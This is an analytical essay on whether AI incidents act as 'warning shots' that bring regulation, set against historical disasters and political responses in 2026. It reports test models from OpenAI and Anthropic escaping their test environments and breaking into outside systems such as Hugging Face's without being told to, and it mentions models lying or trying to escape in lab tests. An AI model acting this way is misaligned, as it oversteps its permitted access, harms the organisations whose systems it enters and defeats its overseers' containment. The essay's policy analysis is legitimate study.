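Kingdon called the events that push an issue onto the agenda "focusing events", and Thomas Birkland narrowed the term enough to test it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, and it causes harm, or reveals possible future harm, to a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get.

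Some AI incidents fit this definition better than others. A model shutting down a city's water supply would fit well. A model escaping a test might harm nobody in particular, and its developer could know about it weeks before officials or the public do.

In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) calls his original theory of such events "rather mechanistic" and says that an event doesn't guarantee policy change. It can help break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it doesn't create new policies by itself. He has generally looked for an event's effects within two years.

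Opponents can use that limit by delaying a decision, for example by asking for another hearing, until the alarm fades and people start to discuss the cost of the remedy. This way they don't have to win the argument in the first month, and the delay may damage a bill more than attacking it would.

### When the process works and how it fails

For an accident to bring regulation, people have to agree on its cause fairly quickly. Holly Elmore, in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, imagines a misaligned AI that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power outage and another blames a bad firmware update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on, and some people don't believe the finding. Elmore concludes that advocates have to explain the danger before the event if they want people to recognize it.

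Pandemics would be even harder to attribute. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) points out that scientists still can't agree on where COVID-19 came from. Even if they traced an outbreak to a laboratory, they would have to show that the person responsible had needed an AI model's help. That might depend on chat records, which the company might not have kept.

Visible victims also make regulation more likely, and they matter more than technical severity. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which drew little attention outside the security community. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did not reach the pipeline's control systems, but the company stopped the flow of fuel, drivers queued for gas across the Southeast, and the White House got involved.

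Frequent incidents may have the opposite effect by making people used to them. A commenter on Elmore's post quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Some people see a chatbot that threatens its users as a warning, while others see a funny bug that is easy to patch. When nothing terrible follows, the second view seems to prevail. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar complaint about reactions to models that lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests.

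DeLeo and colleagues cite research on disasters finding that opportunities for policy change tend to come as experience accumulates, rather than after a single event. Ten modest AI incidents could therefore build pressure for a law, though they could also make people indifferent. The outcome may depend on whether each incident looks like the same unsolved problem or like a new bug that the company has fixed.

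Even a government that takes a warning seriously may choose the wrong remedy. The Soviet satellite Sputnik hurt nobody when it was launched in 1957, but Congress passed a large education act within a year. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* reports that the National Science Foundation's annual budget had also tripled by 1959. This quick response accelerated the race with the Soviet Union. An AI-assisted attack could similarly persuade Congress to pay for better AI defenses. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines companies arguing after such a disaster that the model was too dumb to notice the misuse and that the solution is a smarter one.

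The first serious incident could also be too large to learn from. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers worked out the probable causes and changed the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligent AI would leave nobody able to do this. In a less extreme case, a severe pandemic could occupy governments for two years while AI development continues.

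Organized opposition can stop a law even when the cause of the harm is obvious and the victims are children. School shootings get enormous attention in the United States but often lead to no new policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such divisive issues, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to keep the other side from controlling the agenda.

### Ten historical cases

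The table includes disasters that produced rules, disasters that produced little, and oversight that needed no disaster.

| Case | Harm beforehand | Response | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Thousands of birth defects abroad, few in the US | US drug law about three months after the story broke there | A weakened Senate bill |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | About 11 million gallons of oil spilled | Oil Pollution Act after 17 months | A long deadlock over similar bills |
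| Boeing 737 MAX, first crash, 2018 | 189 deaths | New instructions for pilots | A regulator that could ground aircraft |
| Boeing 737 MAX, second crash, 2019 | 157 deaths | US grounding within three days; new law after 21 months | The same regulator |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Fuel shortages | Compulsory incident reporting within three weeks | An agency with emergency powers |
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Partial meltdown, no proven deaths | Stricter rules, but no new regulator | A separate nuclear regulator |
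| COVID-19 | At least 15 million deaths | No global restriction on gain-of-function research | Proposals without agreement |
| East Palestine train derailment, 2023 | Chemical fire and evacuations, no deaths | Rail safety bill that never got a floor vote | A rail regulator |
| Separate US nuclear regulator, 1974 | No disaster at a commercial US plant | Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission | Years of complaints about its two roles |
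| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | None known | Rules for research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Scientists' own proposals |

Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, shows how much can depend on timing. The United States largely avoided the harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and opponents had weakened his bill by June 1962. Newspapers told Kelsey's story in July, and President Kennedy signed a much stronger law in October. Its best-known clause requires companies to prove that a drug works, although the trouble with thalidomide was safety. Kefauver had a proposal ready and attached it to a somewhat different problem, much as Kingdon would predict.

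Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to a description of the book from the distributor Woodslane, anger over the Exxon Valdez spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress. Three Mile Island had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and nuclear politics was already polarized. Congress had also made part of the reform five years before the accident, when it took regulation away from the Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted nuclear power, and gave it to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The 1973 oil embargo, a crisis unrelated to reactor safety, helped by giving legislators a reason to reorganize the energy agencies.

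The DNA guidelines are an even clearer example of acting early, but their oversight was limited. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to discuss precautions, and the NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers who took the agency's money, and Congress failed to extend them to private companies. Most frontier AI developers don't depend on federal research grants, so an agency couldn't regulate them by attaching rules to its funding.

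After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the Transportation Security Administration didn't need a new law to order companies to report incidents, because Congress had given it that power after the September 11 attacks. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, has no such power. A minor AI incident would probably produce binding rules much sooner if Congress had already given an agency authority to write them.

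The train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, is the most discouraging case for anyone who expects an AI scare to lead to a law. The cause was clear, the smoke was widely televised, and Ohio's Democratic and Republican senators introduced a joint rail safety bill within a month. A committee approved the bill, but the full Senate never voted on it.

Many of these disasters would have counted as major incidents if an AI system had caused them. Among the cases where harm led to binding rules, only Colonial Pipeline fell well below that threshold. Three Mile Island was close to it, with a cleanup that cost about $1 billion. A warning shot therefore has to lead to binding rules while causing much less harm than many of these disasters did.

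### Why lists of reforms mislead

The table doesn't show how often accidents lead to regulation, because its cases were chosen to illustrate different outcomes. Ordinary lists of reforms "written in blood" are a worse guide, because people usually compile them by starting with well-known laws and looking back for the disaster that preceded each one. Such lists leave out disasters that led to no reform and laws that passed without a disaster.

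A law can also follow an accident by coincidence. Suppose newsworthy accidents in an industry happen at random about once a year, while laws pass for unrelated reasons. The chance that at least one accident occurred in the two years before any given law is 1 − e⁻², or about 86 percent. A historian could then find a plausible trigger for most of these laws, though accidents caused none of them. AI incidents now happen much more often than once a year, so almost any AI law will closely follow one.

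Even when an accident did matter, it may only have made a law pass sooner. Congress might have passed some version of the drug law in 1963 or 1964 without thalidomide. A change in timing can decide a forecast about which event comes first, but it is a smaller effect than producing a law that would otherwise never have passed.

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, avoided much of this by starting with countries instead of reforms. They compared how 85 countries scored their own progress on 22 disaster-preparedness activities in 2007–2011 and in 2011–2015. They then checked whether countries with more frequent or more severe floods, storms and other hazards in the first period improved more in the second.

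In general they didn't. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, whether the researchers measured deaths, people affected, economic losses or the number of events. Chile and Japan both suffered far more deaths than their long-term averages, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 on a five-point scale while Japan's barely moved.

About three-quarters of the countries reported improvement. Most countries that had just suffered a disaster were reforming, but countries without a recent disaster were reforming at least as much. Someone who looked only at the first group might well have credited the disasters for the reforms.

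This study should lower confidence in the warning-shot hypothesis, but it can't settle the matter for AI. Governments graded themselves, and a government embarrassed by a flood might have begun grading itself more harshly. Preparing for natural disasters is also different from regulating an industry. No industry causes these disasters and lobbies against reform, but an angry public also has no one to regulate.

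Gun policy is closer to AI in that respect. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin compared US states with and without mass shootings in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020). A mass shooting led to about 15 percent more gun bills in the state's legislature over the following year. States with Republican-controlled legislatures then enacted more laws that loosened restrictions, while the researchers found no significant effect on the laws enacted under Democratic control. An AI incident under a president who thinks companies should regulate themselves could likewise produce a surge in bills and another voluntary accord.

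To build a fair sample for AI, researchers would list every dangerous failure above a fixed size in several industries before looking at how governments responded. They would follow each failure for the same period, perhaps Birkland's two years, and compare it with similar industries and periods in which nothing had gone wrong. They would count only rules that imposed an outside check because, as DeLeo and colleagues note, many laws passed after disasters just send more money to existing programs.

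Near misses would be the hardest to study, because most leave no public record. Aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976, so researchers can study close calls that never became news. AI companies still largely decide what to disclose about their failures. The near misses that people have heard of are probably the more alarming ones, so near misses in general will seem to lead to regulation more often than they do.

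## What did the incidents of 2026 change?

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the models to do this. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

The intrusion was a near miss. It killed or injured no one, and neither company has disclosed anything that suggests losses close to $1 billion. OpenAI's August 26 account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that the models obtained "limited private data" and did not affect OpenAI's customer data. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had altered its public models, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). Many other companies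 use those models, so altering them could have done far more damage. OpenAI still called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also escaped from tests and got into real computer systems (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). By the end of September, AI companies had disclosed several such cases, some involving government websites (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Politicians' actions that autumn may therefore have been a reaction to the whole series, not just the first intrusion.

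### The responses in order

Observers disagreed early on about whether people were heeding the warning. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained the following week that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the hack implied. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argued that the mood in AI policy seemed to be shifting, which was puzzling because little about the hack was new.

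The table sorts the main responses by how much the intrusion contributed to them. "Already coming" means people had done most of the work before July 16. "Accelerated" means something similar would probably have happened anyway, but later or in a weaker form. "New" means the response had no obvious forerunner.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days after OpenAI's announcement | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
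| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act introduced | 2 | Already coming |
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act introduced | 2 | Already coming |
| August 24 | A sponsor seeks containment rules in the FRONTIER Act | 34 | New |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | 49 | Accelerated at most |
| September 10 | Senate inquiry into OpenAI becomes public | 51 | New |
| September 14 | Trump's "hoax" posts | 55 | New, but a reply to warnings of extinction |
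| September 29 | Joint Commitment signed at the White House | 70 | Accelerated |
| September 29 | Lawsuit against OpenAI over the intrusion | 70 | New |
| September | California's SB 813 signed | 42 to 71 | Already coming |
| Mid-October | Federal Trade Commission confirms subpoenas | About 86 | New or accelerated |

### Bills that were already written

The AI Kill Switch Act looks like the quickest response. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the hack as a reason for the bill.

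But the U.S. House draft is stamped "July 13, 2026 (1:07 p.m.)". Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days later, and OpenAI did not connect its own models to it until July 20, so the draft's sponsors could not have been responding to the incident.

The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from very large AI systems that they offer to others. Each would have to be able to cut off users or shut a system down, and would have 15 days to report a serious incident. A company that ignored an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. Companies could ask the government to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime.

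The bill's wording is further evidence that it came before the Hugging Face intrusion. It excludes incidents that happen during structured testing, and TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that the intrusion may therefore not qualify. A lawyer could argue that it does, because the bill describes red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. Still, sponsors who wrote the bill because of the hack would very likely have made sure that it clearly covered the hack.

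Lieu and Moran had other reasons to act. In their announcement, they also mention the export controls that the Commerce Department used in June to block two Anthropic models. In late June, Moran had introduced a separate bill on reporting AI incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The intrusion did not produce the kill-switch bill, though it may have determined when the two men announced it and how many reporters came.

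The FRONTIER Act has a similar history. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes it as part of the Great American AI Act framework, whose June draft already provided for independent audits. The final text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office is stamped July 22, the morning after OpenAI's announcement. Drafters had time to change a sentence or two after the announcement, but not to devise an auditing system.

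The timing shows that the incidents did not prompt the main state laws either. Illinois enacted its audit requirement ten days before Hugging Face disclosed anything, and SB 813 had been before California's legislature since 2025.

None of this counts against the warning-shot hypothesis by itself. John Kingdon's account of policymaking predicts that proposals will be waiting when a crisis comes, and these were. It also predicts that somebody will use the crisis to move them forward, but 2026 fell short of this second prediction. In August Lieu told CNBC, "We need to get this bill across the finish line this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The House has not voted on it. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, hoped that a committee would amend and approve that bill in September, but LegiScan shows no such step.

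### What the intrusion did start

OpenAI changed its behavior sooner than the government did, although not immediately. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Sam Altman was in Washington in the week after the announcement, pushing for a quick release of the model that had just taken part in the hack. By late August the company had locked away the research model mainly responsible, delayed some of its training runs and promised stricter alignment requirements. It also let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. These are real changes, but they were voluntary and OpenAI can reverse them.

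In Congress, the intrusion clearly led to one proposed amendment. On August 10, Subramanyam and other lawmakers asked OpenAI for more information. Two weeks later, he said he wanted the FRONTIER Act to include explicit rules on containment, meaning the barriers that keep a model inside its test environment. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) quotes him saying that the existing text had "assumed" companies would do a lot of this. Lori Trahan has not yet published the full text of her revised bill, so it isn't clear whether it includes these rules.

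The Senate inquiry was also a direct response. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman that he was acting on OpenAI's own report. In the letter, which Solender and Curi (2026, *Scoop*) obtained, he asked the company 16 questions and set a deadline of October 1. He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not done more once its researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue, and complained that the company had redacted important details. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood was incomplete and limited in scope, so it did not settle the matter.

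Hawley also cited three Anthropic researchers who had just put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 percent. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reads their estimate as further support for an inquiry the hack had already justified. That seems right, since nearly all of Hawley's specific complaints concern the hack. Other senators from both parties sent OpenAI their own questions, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

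The inquiry hasn't compelled OpenAI to do much. Hawley invited Altman to a hearing on September 30, and Altman declined. A company spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and that OpenAI had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so Hawley will probably lose the chair in January.

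At the hearing, Hawley promoted a coming bill to make AI companies liable for agents they design recklessly. He summarized it as "If you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He had already co-sponsored a bill on AI product liability in 2025, so the hack gave him a better example for an idea he already held. Liability also differs from oversight because it makes a company pay after the damage, while an auditor is supposed to find the problem first.

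The biggest change may be in the kind of oversight people ask for. Trump's June order dealt with reviews of new models before release, and the Kill Switch bill mainly concerns models that a company offers to others. The July intrusion involved a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a check just before release would have come too late. At the hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended compulsory evaluations during development and internal use. The SAFE AI Act, which members outlined in November, also covers internal deployment. That is probably partly because of the incidents, though its sponsors were also writing after their party had won an election.

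### Subpoenas under old laws

The Federal Trade Commission has gone further than Congress. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

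The probe began in the summer, either before or after July 21. Given the interest in safety incidents, the intrusion probably at least widened the probe, but it may not have started it.

Subpoenas are compulsory, unlike anything in the Joint Commitment. Anthropic has said the probe could be costly and force changes in how it designs its models. But the commission is investigating past conduct under a general law and does not have to examine the next model, so the probe does not belong on the oversight ladder.

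On September 29, a private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California under another old law, the state's computer-access law. The group is asking for an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that hacking laws may sometimes be hard to apply to AI because legislators wrote the laws' intent requirement with human offenders in mind.

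These actions resemble the response to the Colonial Pipeline attack, when an agency that already had emergency powers issued binding rules within weeks. The European Commission likewise used existing powers to demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments seem to act fastest after a near miss when somebody already has the authority to act.

### A resignation and a backlash

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He was 27 and had spent three years at the two companies, Hajdari (2026) reports. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested.

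Coxon gave Axios two main reasons for leaving (*Scoop*, 2026). He thought models were becoming harder to monitor, and he expected competing companies to be tempted to cut corners, although he had not seen Anthropic do so. He also said the recent cyber incidents had made the danger evident. The intrusion probably influenced his decision, but nothing he said suggests he would have stayed without it.

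More than 100 million people saw his post within days, a much larger reaction than his seniority would suggest. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about a million in two days. These figures come from Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

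Models had started breaking into other companies, but Lichtenberg offers two other explanations for the change. One is that Americans had turned against data centers in February and March, so by September many more people were ready to think badly of the AI industry. The other is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and it can start with something as trivial as which accounts share a post first.

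Coxon also had unusual support from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team. Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's claim and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. With this many possible causes and only one viral post, nobody can say how much of the reaction came from the intrusion. The incidents probably contributed to the reaction, because they gave people a recent example of what Coxon was warning about.

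Within about two days, Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Trump, by contrast, wrote on September 14, "I am the Hoax Buster", and compared fears of AI taking control to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He attacked the idea that AI would destroy the world and that robots would march into cities, so he was responding more to the extinction warnings than to the hack.

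The backlash is a drawback that the warning-shot hypothesis tends to leave out. Before September, Trump could have signed a modest audit law without much embarrassment. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) describes him as having made the dispute personal, so signing one now may look like an admission that he was wrong. Republican senators seem to have noticed. Several told Roll Call that AI regulation did not come up in any depth at their policy lunch the next day.

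### An accord in ten weeks

Trump and the AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on September 29, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. It is the year's best evidence that warning shots can prompt action. An administration that had spent months trying to stop states from regulating AI endorsed outside audits of frontier developers after an incident in which nobody was hurt. The East Palestine derailment did far more visible harm but led to no law.

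The intrusion contributed to the accord only indirectly. On September 15, a week after Coxon's resignation, House Speaker Mike Johnson announced that he and Trump "are summoning" AI leaders to the White House. The uproar over extinction, which the summer's incidents had helped cause, seems to have prompted the meeting.

Trump's June order had already set up voluntary federal reviews of new models, days before the release of the Great American AI Act draft, as ArcaMax notes. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation the same week, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Another voluntary arrangement between the administration and the companies was likely before long, so the accord is better described as accelerated than as new. An outside auditor was a less obvious next step, and the events of the summer probably made it easier to include one.

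Saying that the administration *accepted* outside audits is also a stretch, because the companies will hire the auditors and the government gave up nothing. On the day he announced the meeting, Johnson had said that the industry could police itself. The document takes the same position. Roll Call quotes it as saying that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which Trump could sign without changing his mind about regulation.

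The Biden White House obtained its voluntary commitments in July 2023, before any AI model had escaped from a test and hacked anyone. Since a president could get such promises without a near miss, getting them after one is weak evidence that near misses lead to oversight. The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments, but it is still at the lowest level of oversight and does not change the forecast.

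### No law in four and a half months

By December 5, 2026, Congress had passed no binding law on frontier AI safety. Skeptics of warning shots could reasonably call this the result that matters, but Congress had had only four and a half months to act, and its members spent part of that time on summer recess and campaigning for the midterms. Congress took 17 months to legislate after the Exxon Valdez oil spill and 21 months after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash.

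The delay proves little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose Congress has a 50 percent chance of passing a binding law within two years if the warning was effective, and a 20 percent chance otherwise. Two years is the period in which Thomas Birkland usually looks for effects. If a law is equally likely to come in any month of that period, the chance of having one by now would be about 9 percent with an effective warning and 4 percent without, so the absence of a law is almost as likely in either case. Someone who initially thought it 50 percent likely that the warning had been effective should now think it about 48 percent likely.

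There is little public sign that any Republican senator changed position, which would be more informative because a bill will need several of them. Hawley was already sponsoring compulsory testing in 2025. At Hawley's hearing, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa both stressed the need to keep up with China. Ashley Moody, also of Florida, asked about incident reporting, which at least suggests interest. In the House, Moran's reporting bill predates the intrusion. Celeste Maloy, who backed the SAFE AI Act in November, is the most likely to have changed position because of the incidents, but she could have had other reasons.

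Under Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 definition, an event is a warning shot only if it makes most of the doubters much more worried. Kokotajlo testified at Hawley's hearing, and the senators there did not come close to meeting that standard.

The most promising evidence of change among Republican leaders is still private. The last AI bill from John Thune, the Senate's top Republican, relied mostly on companies certifying their own compliance. A Senate draft described by Reuters, which probably came from his current talks, would let the government block unsafe models. If Thune introduces a bill with that power next year, the incidents of 2026 will have helped move him from self-certification to the strongest form of oversight. If negotiators drop that power, it will be hard to name any Republican vote in the Senate that the incidents changed.

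## How soon might a major AI incident come?

By early December 2026, no event had clearly met the threshold for a major AI incident (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage). Forecasters therefore have no past rate to extrapolate from and have to rely on smaller failures, tests of what models can do, and the record of ordinary software disasters.

### What the databases count

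The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports about harm from AI. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents rose 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Extrapolating this trend to predict when a catastrophe will happen would be a mistake, because the counts mostly reflect what journalists report and what the database's editors look for.

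Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026. About 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed faked media around an election there and then searched the local press for older cases. Other incidents happened years earlier, including a wrongful arrest in 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

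Most of the entries also have little to do with disasters. The biggest groups are scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents, and political influence operations, with 25. Another 19 are mostly false citations and similar errors in court filings, journalism and official documents. The 11 entries on AI agents and hacking are more relevant, and include a ransomware operation that reportedly ran on a language model.

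The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor based on news articles. In September 2026 it held about 17,600 "incidents & hazards", roughly eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database. One entry was a warning about AI from China's minister of state security. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, so much of the growth in entries may come from journalists writing more about AI.

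The databases also miss a lot. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which classifies the AI Incident Database's entries, notes that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable. The AI Incident Database (2026) calls its record "always a fraction" of what goes unreported. But journalists would be unlikely to overlook an event that killed 50 people, so the lack of a clear major incident is better evidence than the databases' totals.

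A few entries in the AI Incident Database do involve enough deaths. They include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but the flight software that pushed the planes' noses down followed fixed rules, so few people would call it AI. Another entry concerns the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey, when Google's alert system for Android phones reportedly underestimated the shaking and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. Better warnings might have saved more than 50 lives, but the earthquake was the main cause of the deaths.

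### The school in Minab

The hardest case is a US missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* lists at least 150 dead, many of them children. The US military was choosing targets with the help of Maven, a Palantir software platform that included Anthropic's Claude. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

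The OECD's monitor has at least three entries for this strike, with AI-written summaries. *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) blames a system that was "reportedly Claude" and counts 165 to 180 dead. *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) blames Maven's recommendations. *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) says Claude's exact role is uncertain.

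Reporters investigating the strike mostly found human mistakes. Sources told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably long been on an American target list. Analysts missed the new walls and separate entrance visible in satellite images. An internet search would have turned up the school, so more AI might have prevented the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a later Los Angeles Times report that also points to human mistakes. An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note, and the military's systems did not share information.

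In October, however, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because if Maven drew on an outdated list, it passed on a human error. Maven's speed may also have contributed to the strike, since people who have to check a thousand targets in a day can't spend long on each one.

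One test of whether AI was a main cause is whether the deaths would have happened without it. A Revolutionary Guard compound that had been on the list for years might well have been a target in any American air war on Iran, which suggests that AI was not a main cause. But if planners without Maven could have hit only 200 targets that day, they might have left this one for later, and someone might have found the school in the meantime.

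The strike would normally not count as a major AI incident, because lawful government activity is excluded. But a UN mission, which counted 157 deaths, found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. If it was, the exclusion doesn't apply, and the strike counts if AI was a main cause. The incident would then have come first, about four months before Illinois enacted its audit law. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still had not released them in late November. On the public evidence, people's failure to update a target list is a better explanation than AI, so the forecast treats the question as still open.

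### What the strongest models can do

Tests give a better idea of the next few years than past incidents do. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its design had passed a security review, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

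The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that organizations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

The missing defenders are an important caveat for a large bank, which watches its network around the clock, but less so for a small hospital or water utility, which may have nobody on duty at night. Safeguards work only while the developer controls the model, so a thief who copied it could remove them. The Hugging Face intrusion showed that a model may attack a company without anybody asking it to.

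A typical network breach does far less damage than a major incident would. IBM put the average cost of a data breach at about $4.4 million in 2025, so a billion-dollar event would be more than 200 times as costly. To cause losses that large, an attacker would have to hit something that many other organizations depend on, or do physical damage.

Cryptography is one such thing. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the government's newer standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) takes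 this as a strong sign that no cryptographic collapse is imminent. That seems right for the next few months. But if two labs found weaknesses independently, a third could too, and might not disclose them.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings about encryption had already unsettled markets that week. However, falling share prices don't count toward the threshold.

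Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were reportedly far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Worried employees have more reason than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter, so we can't tell from the article how common this view is. But the reporting does suggest that keeping a model unreleased offers limited protection, and Anthropic itself said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

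### What forecasters expect

Two expert surveys cover AI disasters: Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gives the second survey's figures for the most serious risks. Among public forecasts, Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* is a play-money betting market, and Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* covers a larger disaster. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) collects predictions about what might cause a global catastrophe.

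| Source | Date and sample | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026; AI experts, superforecasters and the public | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | Median expert 62%, superforecaster 70%, public 35% |
| Manifold | October 2025; about 70 traders | AI directly causes an incident with $1 billion in losses, counting each death as $10 million | 25% by the end of 2026, 54% by 2028, 71% by 2030 |
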